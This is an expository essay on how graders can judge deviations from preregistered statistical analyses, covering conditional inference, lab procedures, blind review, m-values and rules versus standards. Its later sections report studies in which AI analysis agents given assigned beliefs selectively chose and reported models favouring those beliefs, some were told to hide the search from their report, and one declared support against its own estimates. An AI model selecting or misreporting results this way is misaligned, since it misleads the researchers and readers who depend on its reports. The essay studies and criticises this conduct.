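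A third reply is to use conditional inference, which calculates error rates only over samples that would have led to the same analysis. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* gives a method in which the researcher states what triggered the deviation, then corrects the estimate and its confidence interval for the fact that she would have reported them only if the trigger occurred. No correction is necessary if the trigger is independent of the new estimate, as with honest mistakes in the plan, new knowledge from outside the data, and results from a separate pilot study.

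The corrected p-value can depend heavily on what triggered the deviation. Suppose the quiz researcher would have reported ranks only if they gave a p-value below 0.05. With no real effect, 5% of samples would meet that condition, and 3% would give a p-value of 0.03 or less. So 60% of the rank results she was willing to report would look at least as good as hers, and her corrected p-value is 0.60. A p-value much further below the threshold would still be small after correction, with 0.0001 rising only to 0.002. If she had instead chosen ranks because of a count of perfect scores with the group labels hidden, her p-value would remain 0.03.

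The paper applies its method to a study of sleep among workers in Chennai. The study's researchers had combined two treatments after seeing the planned results. From their explanation, the paper derives three possible triggers for this change. Depending on the trigger, the correction ranges from zero to large enough to matter economically.

Rubin replies that conditional inference runs into the same problem again. Suppose a researcher abandons her planned experiment for a modified one and calculates the error rate for the modified version alone. If the modified experiment were repeated many times, some samples would call for further deviations. If she forbids them, she gives up the flexibility that justified her first deviation, and her test will be invalid in some samples. But allowing them makes the number of tests unknown again.

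This is a good objection to treating the modified experiment as if it had been the plan all along. It is less damaging to a method that conditions on the trigger, because that method does not require knowing what the researcher would have done with very different data. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* shows that the inference stays valid, though less precise, when she can describe the trigger only for samples close to her own. But the method does require a true account of the trigger, and the researcher may not know whether she would have chosen ranks if they had given p = 0.20.

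Rubin's answer, which he calls the formal inference approach, is to attach the error rate only to the inference a researcher reports. On this approach, a claim based on one test at the 5% level has a 5% error rate, however many other tests she ran. He compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs and reporting only the positive result, which does not make that athlete's test less accurate. But the athletes' tests concern 20 different people, while the quiz researcher's two tests address the same question about the same students. Readers want to know whether writing summaries helps, and searching through tests makes a false answer more likely. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias such wider conclusions, but he does not count this as an inflated error rate. A grader who adopted his approach would need a reason other than the Type I error rate to penalise a hidden search.

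### Grading a single analysis

Rubin is right that a preregistration with an open-ended permission to deviate has no known error rate. But the plan can still help a grader judge severity, because it identifies the test the researcher would otherwise have run. The grader can ask for that test's result and see whether the finding depends on the switch. Without a plan, the quiz researcher could report p = 0.03 from a rank-based test and nobody would know that another test had been considered.

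Mayo says that data dredging bothers her because it does a poor job of separating real effects from spurious ones in the case at hand, rather than because it damages long-run reliability. A grader of one analysis likewise needs to know how easily that analysis, chosen the way the researcher chose it, could have produced a false claim, which a long-run error rate does not measure.

The error rate can be too high in a particular case even when the overall rate is good. Suppose the tutored students' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 and the others' have 1. The ratio is below 1.5, so the researcher keeps Student's test under the written rule. If these values are close to the true ones, the test's error rate is about 10%. A grader should notice this and ask for Welch's result, even though the researcher followed the rule.

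The 61% that Rochon and colleagues found applies to samples from skewed populations that happened to pass as normal, and such samples are rare. When a sample of 60 people passes the normality check, a grader will usually do better to accept the result than to assume the sample is one of these exceptions. Outside knowledge can change that. Response times, for example, are usually skewed, so a set that looks normal should not reassure a grader much.

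A simulation of the chosen test is a reasonable guide to its error rate if the researcher switched after a diagnostic that did not reveal the result. If she switched after seeing the result, the simulation will understate the error rate because it leaves out the analyses she passed over. In the tutoring study, a late switch to Welch's test can still earn a good mark because the researcher had no other serious remedy to choose. In the quiz study, the grader should treat the effect of writing summaries as unsettled, even if the researcher's reason for using ranks is sincere.

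## Procedures that leave less for a grader to judge

The quiz researcher's sincerity would matter less if a written rule had required her to use ranks, or if she had chosen them before seeing either p-value. Researchers can arrange for both, and can also show readers how much a conclusion depends on the choice. These procedures leave the grader fewer decisions to make, often because someone else has already made them.

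### Defaults and contingency rules

The simplest way to avoid a justified deviation is to plan a test that doesn't need the doubtful assumption. If the tutoring researcher had planned Welch's test, she would have reported p = 0.10 and had no deviation to justify.

Donald Green's research group at Columbia University does something similar in all its experiments. By default, the lab calculates standard errors with the Bell–McCaffrey adjustment, which extends Welch's approach to regressions, which can adjust for other variables. For p-values, it uses a Studentized permutation test. In the tutoring study, a computer would divide the difference between the groups by its standard error. It would then redraw the lottery 10,000 times, each time labelling a different 20 applicants as tutored and recalculating the ratio. The p-value is roughly the share of redrawn lotteries with a ratio at least as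 extreme as the real one.

This test doesn't need normally distributed scores, but it needs a standard error that allows for unequal variances, because shuffling the scores and comparing only the raw differences would give false positives about as often as Student's test. The lab fixes the random seed (1234567) so that nobody can repeat the shuffling until the p-value looks better.

A robust default test can't fix a poor measure. If the quiz researcher had planned the permutation test, she couldn't have cited the shape of the scores as a reason to abandon it, but the quiz would still have been too easy. A grader also has to check that the default suits the data, since even Welch's test can give misleading results with skewed scores and unequal groups.

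When no single default will work, researchers can write a contingency rule or combine several into a decision tree. Willroth and Atherton suggest trees for unreliable measures and violated assumptions. The template *Pre-analysis Plan Outline* has space for thresholds at which researchers will drop an outcome measure, for instance if it varies too little. Such a threshold might have caught the ceiling effect in the quiz study.

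The interest researcher could have registered this tree for her ten-item questionnaire:

1. If alpha is at least 0.60, use all ten items.
2. If it is lower, remove the item that correlates least with the total of the others.
3. If alpha is now at least 0.60, use the nine remaining items. Otherwise, use all ten.

For any given dataset, this tree allows only one questionnaire, whereas a researcher free to drop up to two items can choose from 56. A grader can rerun the tree in seconds. But with an alpha of 0.45, it leads back to the full questionnaire. If all ten items are equally weak, removing one lowers alpha to about 0.42. If two items are unrelated to interest, removing one of those two raises alpha only to about 0.48. The tree stops her from searching for a better correlation but leaves her with the poor measure. It would probably also keep a mistranslated item, and she would then need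 to justify a deviation from her own rule.

Decision trees also grow quickly, since three yes-or-no checks produce eight combinations and six produce 64. Willroth and Atherton give the example of structural equation modelling, which fits a whole network of relationships at once. A researcher may need three backup plans, one each for unsuitable variable distributions, poor model fit and failed assumptions. They accept that researchers cannot anticipate every path. Each written rule also has its own error rate, which the researcher should estimate by simulation before adopting the rule.

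### Standard operating procedures

A laboratory can write its rules once and use them in many studies. Lin and Green (2016), in *Standard Operating Procedures*, note that plans take a long time to write and may still miss problems that arise during data collection. They propose that a lab keep a document of default practices to follow whenever a plan doesn't cover an issue. It could include routine steps such as removing duplicate survey responses, which some researchers in Claesen and colleagues' sample had thought too standard to mention.

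The Green Lab's own document contains many definite rules. If no more than 10% of a covariate's values are missing, the researchers replace them with the overall average. If more are missing, they normally add a variable that marks the gaps. They don't delete outliers merely for being very large or very small.

The lab's rule on inattentive survey respondents allows researchers to exclude people who fail an attention check only if nothing about the treatment could make inattention more common in one arm and there is no sign that the exclusions have made the arms differ. To look for such signs, researchers compare the arms on failure rates, the background characteristics of the people who remain, and the outcomes of the people who failed. They treat a p-value below 0.05 on any of these comparisons as a warning. In the flood study, 55% of one arm and 35% of the other failed (p < 0.001), so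 under this rule the researcher would analyse everyone.

However, the lab's default operating procedures do not override a plan, so they would not have helped the flood researcher, whose plan already had an exclusion rule.

Passing these checks wouldn't prove that an exclusion was safe, either. In the survey about a nuclear strike, two groups had similar failure rates, but mostly men failed in one and mostly women in the other. If each full group was half women, women would make up about 52% of the people who remained in the first group and 49% in the second. A study would need roughly 5,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably.

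For some problems, the lab relies on people instead of rules. If new background data turn up after random assignment, the researchers ask a "blind jury" of colleagues which variables they would have included had the data been available before registration. The jurors don't see any estimates, or anything that suggests whether a variable would make the effect look larger. When participants drop out unevenly, a jury may have to decide whether to believe an assumption that narrows the possible range of the effect. The flood researcher needed a similar assumption to narrow her limits. The lab reports the planned analysis whatever the jury decides.

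Operating procedures let a grader check many steps that would otherwise be unregistered. The grader needs the version in force when the researchers registered the study, because the lab keeps revising them. Some conditions, such as whether a treatment could affect attention, still require judgement.

### Plans written as code

Researchers can also write the analysis as a program before they collect data. The gold standard, according to *Preregistration and Transparency*, is to simulate a dataset that looks like the expected one and register a script that runs on it. A computer can't run a vague instruction, so the script has to specify every exclusion and every option of the test.

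The researchers must also specify what each result will mean. In the chapter's plan for comparing two actors' films, the prediction is that the films are equally good, and a difference of less than half a rating point is considered too small to matter. The prediction is refuted if an ordinary test finds a difference, even if a second test rules out a difference larger than half a point. It is supported if only the second test is significant, and the result is inconclusive if neither is. A grader needs no statistical judgement to apply these criteria.

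Writing the program early exposes gaps in the plan. A script for the interest study might fail at the first blank answer, which would force the researcher to decide how to treat missing items. The Green Lab tries its code on real background data with made-up outcomes. This can reveal that a covariate singles out one participant and makes the standard error impossible to compute. The researchers can then drop the covariate before they analyse the real outcomes.

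Simulation can also reveal a bad test. If the tutoring researcher had simulated 20 widely spread scores and 80 tightly clustered ones, she would have seen Student's test give false positives 18% of the time. But she would have had to suspect unequal variances first. If she had given both groups the same standard deviation, she would have seen a false positive rate of 5% and missed the problem. If the quiz researcher had simulated bell-shaped scores around 14 out of 20, she would have seen almost no ceiling effect. Her script would then have run on the real scores without an error message and printed p = 0.07.

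A plan's code can also contradict its text. R's standard t-test function runs Welch's test unless the user asks for Student's. If the text specifies Student's test and the script uses the default, the grader has to decide which test was planned. Researchers can avoid this by stating whether the text or the code takes precedence.

### Deciding without seeing the result

Rules written in advance cover only the problems someone anticipated. For other problems, researchers can examine the data while the main result stays hidden. Drug trials formalize this as blind review. ICH E9, an international standard for trial statistics that the FDA publishes as guidance, defines blind review as checking the data after the last observation on the last patient and before the treatment codes are revealed.

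During this period, the reviewers may decide on exclusions, the handling of outliers and data transformations. They may add covariates that other recent research has identified, and may reconsider whether to use a parametric test, such as a t-test, or a nonparametric one, such as a rank-based test. If they change a principal feature of the analysis, they must formally amend the protocol. The trial's staff record when they finalised the analysis plan and when they broke the blind. Anyone who worked on an unblinded interim analysis does not take part in the review.

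The quiz researcher would have had much the same protection if she had chosen between the t-test and a rank-based test with the group labels hidden. A grader would still have to ask whether a rank-based test suited her question, but not whether she would have found her reason as persuasive if the p-values had been reversed.

Blinding would help the interest researcher even more. She could choose among all 56 versions of her questionnaire without seeing the quiz scores, so she could not pick the one that correlated best with them. Her choice might still be poor, but it would not raise the false-positive rate.

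The tutoring study is harder to blind because checking for unequal variances means looking at the groups separately. Labeling them A and B wouldn't hide which is which, since one has 20 members and the other 80. But a colleague could subtract each group's average from its scores before giving them to the researcher, who would then see how much each group's scores varied but not which group had done better.

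A blind decision can still be wrong. Under E9, excluding patients who turn out to be ineligible is free of bias only if staff measured the criterion before randomisation, can detect violations objectively, check all patients equally closely, and exclude every patient found to violate it. The flood study's attention check would fail the first condition even if the researchers chose a new pass mark without seeing what anyone would pay for flood defences, because people answered the check after reading the article.

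Sometimes the effect is also visible in blinded data. If the unlabelled quiz scores formed a tall spike at 20 and a separate hump around 13, the researcher might guess that one group had done much better. E9 calls for "special care" in such cases but does not define it. Outside drug trials, a researcher often has the labels and the scores in the same spreadsheet, so a grader has to trust her when she says she didn't look at the labels.

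### Time-stamping and approving changes

Blind decisions are more convincing when a dated record shows that they were made before the results were known. Researchers who registered a study with PsychArchives, a psychology repository, can submit a new version of the plan if they want to change it before they have access to the data. The new version normally gets its own timestamp and permanent identifier, and the old version stays on record. The Open Science Framework, another registry, also allows time-stamped updates, but Willroth and Atherton advise against updating a plan once the results are known.

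In *Multi-Stage Registration*, Cas Goos extends this to the whole study. Researchers work in stages, such as collecting the data, cleaning them and testing the hypothesis. They register the current state of the project before each stage and enter every deviation in a public logbook as they finish that stage. In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Reggie can add 40 participants and remove four, then record when and why he did so before he runs his main analysis. Goos would still call that analysis confirmatory. Reggie adds more comparisons after he knows the main result, so those are exploratory.

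This would suit the interest study well. The students answer the questionnaire before they take the quiz, so the researcher could calculate its reliability, choose the items and register them before any quiz scores existed. The timestamp would then rule out any influence of the result on that choice. The quiz researcher already had all her data, so a timestamp would show only when she wrote her decision down, and she could have run both tests before then.

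Goos recommends Git, a program that stores every version of a project's files. Git lets users set the date of an entry and rewrite a project's history, so Goos goes too far in describing its public record as impossible to alter without deleting the whole project. A copy deposited with an independent registry is better evidence.

Goos also concedes that researchers can misreport what they knew, and that there is little or no evidence on whether the method works. One of his conditions also requires judgement. An analysis is confirmatory only if the information available before its final registration was not enough to predict the outcome reliably. A grader would have to decide, for instance, whether the quiz researcher could reliably predict the outcome from the count of perfect scores among the summary writers.

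Before a study's results exist, journals that publish registered reports review its introduction, methods and planned analysis and decide whether to accept it. Authors who later need to change the plan normally consult the editor, who can approve the change. Before comparing the two arms, the flood researcher could send the editor her ambiguous question, the two articles and the failure counts, and ask to drop the question. If the editor agrees, a grader can later check whether she did what the editor approved.

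But the editor still judges the deviation on its merits, only earlier and without knowing the result. Another editor might have refused it, since the editors in Willroth and Atherton's survey differed widely over disclosed deviations. The editor also has to take the researcher's word that she hasn't yet compared the arms.

### Showing what depends on the choice

Once the results are known, researchers can still report the planned analysis beside the changed one. Willroth and Atherton recommend this whenever possible. Under E9, if the protocol has no procedure for outliers, the trial's statisticians should run one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' influence, then discuss any differences.

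A pair of results is easy to check but can be hard to interpret. The quiz researcher would report 0.07 and 0.03, and readers would see that her finding depends on the test. The tutoring researcher would report 0.01 from Student's test and 0.10 from Welch's, but these are not equally good answers, because Student's standard error is wrong for her data. Agreement can also mislead if both analyses share a flaw. For example, two tests of the quiz scores could agree even though the quiz was too easy.

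A sensitivity analysis extends the comparison to every plausible remedy. The interest researcher could calculate the correlation for all 56 versions of her questionnaire. If nearly all of them fell between 0.20 and 0.28, a grader could stop worrying about which items she had dropped.

If the results vary more, counting how many support the finding isn't enough to show whether it holds. The flood researcher could list twenty slightly different exclusion rules alongside the one analysis that includes everyone. Most of her results would then agree because they shared the same bias.

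The weight each analysis deserves can also depend on the study's purpose. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is better than the alternative, including patients who didn't take it properly usually shrinks the estimated benefit, so analyzing all patients is the cautious choice. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, including them can hide a real disadvantage. E9 therefore advises caution about relying on an analysis of all patients in such trials.

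### The m-value

Listing plausible analyses by hand is slow, and the list includes only those its writer thinks of. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use AI agents to generate the analyses. They then calculate an m-value ("multiverse value"), the probability that an analysis path drawn at random from the defensible ones would lead to a result at least as extreme as the published one. An analysis path is a complete set of choices that leads from the data to a result. Unlike a p-value, which is calculated over hypothetical datasets analyzed the same way, an m-value is calculated over different analyses of the same dataset.

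The usual version is two-sided:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result this low or lower, share with a result this high or higher)

If 10 of 1,000 available analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

Miao and colleagues estimated m-values for a study in which many research teams used the same survey data to examine whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They proceeded in four steps:

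1. A language model wrote three researcher personas, one favourable to immigration, one opposed and one neutral.
2. Twenty agents per persona analysed the data. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using its earlier results to decide what to try next, and logged all of them.
3. AI reviewers removed analyses with major methodological errors, which left 4,392 of roughly 6,000.
4. The team located each human result within the distribution of the agents' results.

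The reference distribution cost about $100 to generate and can serve for any claim about the same question and data. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) ranged from −5.3 to 2.9. Careful analyses of these data could therefore find a strong negative effect, a significant positive effect, or no significant effect.

Of the 897 human analyses, conducted by 42 teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' distribution, about 5% and 1% would have fallen below those thresholds. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses.

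Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but human teams could also differ from the agents for other reasons. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses had also passed a review for major errors. The paper describes no such review for the human analyses, so some of the extreme human results may be mistakes.

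The m-value also depends on who decides which analyses are plausible. Here, the researchers set the agents' instructions and the review standard, which a language model applied. The model had to pass an analysis if "a competent applied researcher could defend" it as a reasonable way to answer the question, and fail one with an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. The instructions also told the agents to vary the outcome, the sample, the statistical method and four other kinds of choice. An analysis may therefore be common in the distribution because the agents had to keep varying their choices, whether or not many researchers would have chosen it.

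Miao and colleagues state that an m-value is always relative to a declared distribution and can change with the personas, prompts and software. When they rebuilt the distribution with a different model and agent software, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This shows that the two AI systems produced similar distributions, but not that either weighted the analyses appropriately.

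An unusual analysis can also be the right one. Suppose 98 of 100 agents given the tutoring data run Student's test, two run Welch's, and the reviewer passes them all. Welch's test gives the smaller t statistic, so its m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and the better analysis looks suspicious. The m-value doesn't depend on the plan either, so a researcher who registers an unusual analysis and follows it exactly may get a low m-value without having selected anything. A grader can use a low m-value as a reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis, but not as evidence that the choice was bad.

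### A problem nobody planned for

Suppose the quiz researcher learns, before scoring the quizzes, that the lecturer posted a recording of the lecture online during the week. Fourteen students watched it, ten from the group that wrote summaries and four from the other group. Her analysis plan doesn't cover this, so she has to decide whether to keep those students in the analysis.

Under the Green Lab's procedures, researchers should be wary of exclusions that the treatment may have affected. Writing a summary could well have made students curious enough to watch the recording. But the difference between the two rates (25% and 10%) has a p-value of about 0.08, which is above the lab's 0.05 threshold for flagging a difference. The researcher can decide on the exclusion before she sees any scores, record her decision in a time-stamped update, and then report the result with and without the fourteen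 students. AI agents could add hundreds of other analyses.

The quiz researcher still can't tell from this whether watching the recording was part of the effect she wanted to study. A teacher deciding whether to assign summaries would probably count it, because students who revisit the lecture learn more, but a psychologist asking whether summarising itself strengthens memory would not. The psychologist still can't simply drop the fourteen students, because they may have been the keenest. The quiz researcher has to decide which question her study was meant to answer, and a grader has to judge whether her analysis fits that question.

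## Whether judging justifications brings back open-ended evaluation

Written rules and outcome-blind review settle many deviations before a grader sees them, but others still turn on merit. A sceptic could conclude that grading justifications defeats the purpose of having a plan:

1. A plan is useful to a grader because the grader can check adherence without judging whether the analysis is any good.
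2. Data sometimes defeat a plan, so the grader has to accept some deviations.
3. To decide which deviations to accept, the grader has to judge their merit.
4. Judging the merit of a deviation is as open-ended as judging an analysis that never had a plan.

If these premises are all true, a grader who accepts good reasons for deviating gains nothing from having a plan to grade against. The argument depends most on the last premise, that a plan stops helping once the analyst departs from it. The other premises are also slightly overstated.

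### Testing the premises

Checking adherence takes less judgement than assessing merit, but it often takes some. In the trials that Ying and colleagues examined, investigators had fully defined only about one outcome in eight beforehand, so a grader would have had to interpret most of the outcomes. A plan stays useful after a deviation because the grader can still ask for the result of the planned test.

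A grader could reject all deviations. In the tutoring study, that would mean insisting on a test with an 18% false-positive rate, which is hard to defend. A more attractive option is to require disclosure and let readers judge the merits.

Someone has to judge the merit of a deviation, but it needn't be the grader. A journal could decide once to accept Welch's test in place of Student's whenever the groups differ in size and one standard deviation is at least 1.5 times the other. Its graders would then only have to check the group sizes and standard deviations. This works for common problems with a standard remedy, but nobody could have written such a rule for the flood researcher's ambiguous question about a recent event.

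Judging a deviation is less open-ended than judging an unplanned analysis. In the quiz study, the researcher might have scored all 20 questions, dropped the five easiest or dropped the ten easiest. She might have excluded nobody, students who took less than two minutes, or students who took less than three. And she might have used a t-test, a rank-based test or a model that allows for the ceiling. Without a plan, a grader sees one of 27 possible analyses and doesn't know how many of the others she tried. With the plan, the grader can confirm that she kept to the planned measure and exclusions, and then has only the choice among three tests to judge.

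Each further deviation multiplies the possibilities. If she had also changed the exclusion rule, there would be nine, and if she had changed all three choices, there would be 27 again. A single deviation can be just as bad if it has many possible remedies, as with the 56 versions of the interest questionnaire. So the premise is wrong about a researcher who departs from her plan once and has few alternatives, but close to right about one who departs from it on every choice.

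A plan also shifts the burden of proof from the grader to the researcher. Without one, the grader has to find something wrong with the analysis the researcher picked. Competent statisticians could defend using ranks for the quiz scores, so the analysis passes and p = 0.03 counts as a finding. With a plan, the researcher has to show that the planned t-test was unsuitable. Competent statisticians could defend that test too, so she hasn't shown this, and p = 0.07 stands as the main result. The grader only has to recognize that statisticians reasonably disagree, not decide which of them are right.

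The burden of proof will count against some researchers who have good reasons they can't prove. The grader also has to decide how much proof is enough. But that question is still narrower than whether an analysis is good, because the grader has a named default, a diagnostic that should show why the default failed, and the date the researcher made the change.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have a similar debate about how precise laws should be. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow contrasts a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers who write a rule decide which speeds are too dangerous before anyone drives, while a standard leaves that decision to a court afterwards.

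Kaplow argues that a rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply and makes it harder for drivers to know in advance what the court will allow. Rules are therefore worth writing for situations that come up often. For rare situations, waiting until one occurs takes less work than legislating for hundreds that never occur.

A planned t-test is a rule that a researcher has written for a single study, and "accept justified deviations" is a standard. Kaplow's point about frequency suggests writing rules for common problems and using standards for rare ones. Unequal variances turn up in thousands of studies, so a journal or a laboratory can sensibly write a rule for them, as the Green Lab has done for missing covariates. An ambiguous question about one newspaper article will probably never come up again, so graders have to apply a standard. If graders publish their decisions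 and later graders follow them, the standard gradually turns into a set of rules, much as court decisions become precedents.

Kaplow argues that a rule can be as complex as its drafters like, and that people who call rules crude and standards flexible are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A decision tree with 64 branches is still a rule, though it takes a lot of work to write and most of its branches will never apply.

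The analogy is imperfect because a judge who decides what counts as excessive speed was not driving the car. A researcher who proposes a replacement for her planned test also writes the justification, and she may already know which replacement gives her a finding. Fixing the content of the standard beforehand therefore matters more in research than in traffic law. A journal can reduce the problem by showing the grader the diagnostics and the proposed remedy without the p-values, so that at least the grader doesn't know which answer would produce a finding.

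With a standard, the researcher still can't be sure what the grader will accept, and two graders may disagree. How serious this is depends on how well people and models judge analyses.

### Opposed beliefs and approved analyses

Miao and colleagues also ran an experiment on prior beliefs with the AI agents they used to calculate the m-value. It covered four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, twenty agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and another twenty received the opposing belief. Every agent had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously, and nobody told the agents to look for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models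 over ten rounds and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, but the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

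A second AI system, built on a different model, reviewed all 160 reported analyses. It saw the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the analysis about as detailed as one in a published paper. It applied the standard the team also used for the m-value, failing only analyses with serious errors. It passed 137 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between opposing beliefs. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses under the same instructions, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis in 31 cases (78%).

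The reviewers agreed with one another less than these pass rates suggest. When most analyses pass, two reviewers will often give the same verdict by luck, so statisticians correct for chance:

agreement coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, takes chance agreement to be how often two reviewers would match if each handed out their actual number of passes at random. Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. If both reviewers pass 95 of 100 analyses and give the same verdict on 92, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. Miao and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. Chance agreement is then small when nearly everything passes, and the same two reviewers get an AC1 of 0.91.

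The human reviewers' AC1 averaged 0.30. Since individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, this means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. If each had passed 69% of the analyses at random, they would have matched about 57% of the time.

The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, for an AC1 of 0.52, which Miao and colleagues call moderate agreement. But a reviewer who passed every analysis without reading it would have matched the majority on 31 and scored 0.72. AC1 isn't lowered when reviewers agree on an easy set of analyses, but it can also be high for a reviewer who never fails anything. These figures are therefore weak evidence that either the people or the AI reviewer could pick out the bad analyses.

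### Defensible choices, selected for their results

Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would have missed how the agents reached their conclusions. Most of the analyses may well have had no major errors. But if an agent fits 100 sound models and reports only the one it prefers, the summary contains a sound model and omits the other 99.

Miao and colleagues had logs of everything the agents ran, so they could trace where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened as the agents used each round's results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked which model to report. This is good evidence for writing a plan early, because the beliefs had little effect until the agents had results to respond to.

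The agents' notes show how reasonable each step could look. Two agents with opposing assigned beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent assigned the anti-immigration belief took this as a consistent negative effect. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That is a sensible objection, and a reviewer would probably welcome it. But only the agent whose assigned belief conflicted with the result raised it.

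The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving were much more likely to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer has no reason to object to an analysis that used arrivals, and can't tell whether the agent would still have used them if they had given the opposite result.

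Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from the description of an analysis whether its estimate would be positive. Given a random pair of analyses, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. So a description can show which way a choice tends to push the result, even though it doesn't show why the analyst made that choice. A grader who knows that a deviation usually pushes the result towards the analyst's hypothesis has grounds to ask for stronger evidence that the deviation was necessary.

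In one version of the immigration experiment, the team told every agent in advance exactly which quantity to estimate. A similar gap remained, because the agents could still choose the countries, years, statistical method and other variables. A plan that names only the main outcome and the main comparison leaves the same choices open.

### An auditor that reads the whole transcript

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor much more to work with. It read the entire record of each run, including the code, the intermediate results and the final report. The analysts used one of three datasets, including the red-card data, and received one of five sets of instructions. The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). The share it failed depended heavily on the instructions:

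| What the analyst was told | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| The same, with support as the overriding goal and no mention of the exercise in the report | 57% |

Runs that searched for support failed the audit more than twice as often as the others, and the auditor flagged searching through specifications much more often in the runs it failed than in those it passed. A judge who can see the process therefore catches some, but not all, of the selection that would be invisible in a final report. Depending on the dataset, analysts with the most aggressive instructions were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to declare the hypothesis supported than those told it was probably false. Removing the failed runs narrowed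 this difference but didn't eliminate it.

The auditor also caught more from some analysts than from others. When told to search for the strongest defensible support, one model (Qwen3 Coder) failed the audit 82% of the time and another (Qwen3 235B) only 33%. The second model may have searched less, or it may have left a more respectable record. In a few runs, an analyst declared the hypothesis supported when its estimate pointed the other way, and the auditor didn't reliably notice. The team corrected those runs with a simple program that compared the signs, which suggests automating whatever a program can check before asking a model to judge.

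Telling agents that the hypothesis was true or false made only a modest difference in this study, whereas a stated belief was enough to produce opposing conclusions in Miao and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because their agents had to search more. Miao and colleagues required 100 varied models from each agent and told it to recall its perspective at the start of each round.

Bertran and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to grading deviations. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they thought it was warranted. The analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. Having a stated default seems to have kept the analysts close together even though they were free to depart from it. But the test covered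 only one method on one dataset, and it doesn't show how far analysts would have strayed if they had wanted a particular answer.

### Evidence from judging research proposals

Grading a deviation also requires research judgement that is hard to score, because nobody has the right answer to compare with. The closest recent test of such judgement in models, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asks them which of two AI safety research proposals is better and scores them by how often they agree with experienced researchers. The evidence is indirect, because choosing a project differs from deciding whether a t-test has failed, but both involve weighing reasons.

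Ten researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals, and at first their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their ratings in pairs and revise them. Agreement rose to 68% for the judgements in which they reported strong confidence. The team limited its final test to clear cases, using 92 of these high-confidence comparisons in which the scores also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. It estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the answers in these cases 77% of the time.

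The recorded discussions explain some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work elsewhere. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Graders who weigh severity against validity are likely to disagree in the same way, and more careful reading won't settle it. A simulation could at least settle some differences in expectations, such as how much skewed scores affect the accuracy of a t-test.

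The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored in that range. Several of those models, including Claude Opus 5, were released after Fable 5.

Some of the models' errors suggest precautions for graders. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. Anyone who uses a model to compare a planned test with its replacement should therefore present them in both orders and check whether the verdict changes when the analyst's argument for the replacement is left out.

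A low score on this test doesn't prove poor judgement. One reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little text and had no web search. The ten-minute figure matches the study's schedule, which allowed 150 minutes to read and discuss 15 proposals. A more fundamental problem is that a model that disagrees with researchers might be right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because it uses conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 1,099 machine-learning proposals.

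Models do far better where an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, and a program scored the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could see the score after each attempt and try again, and it matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time.

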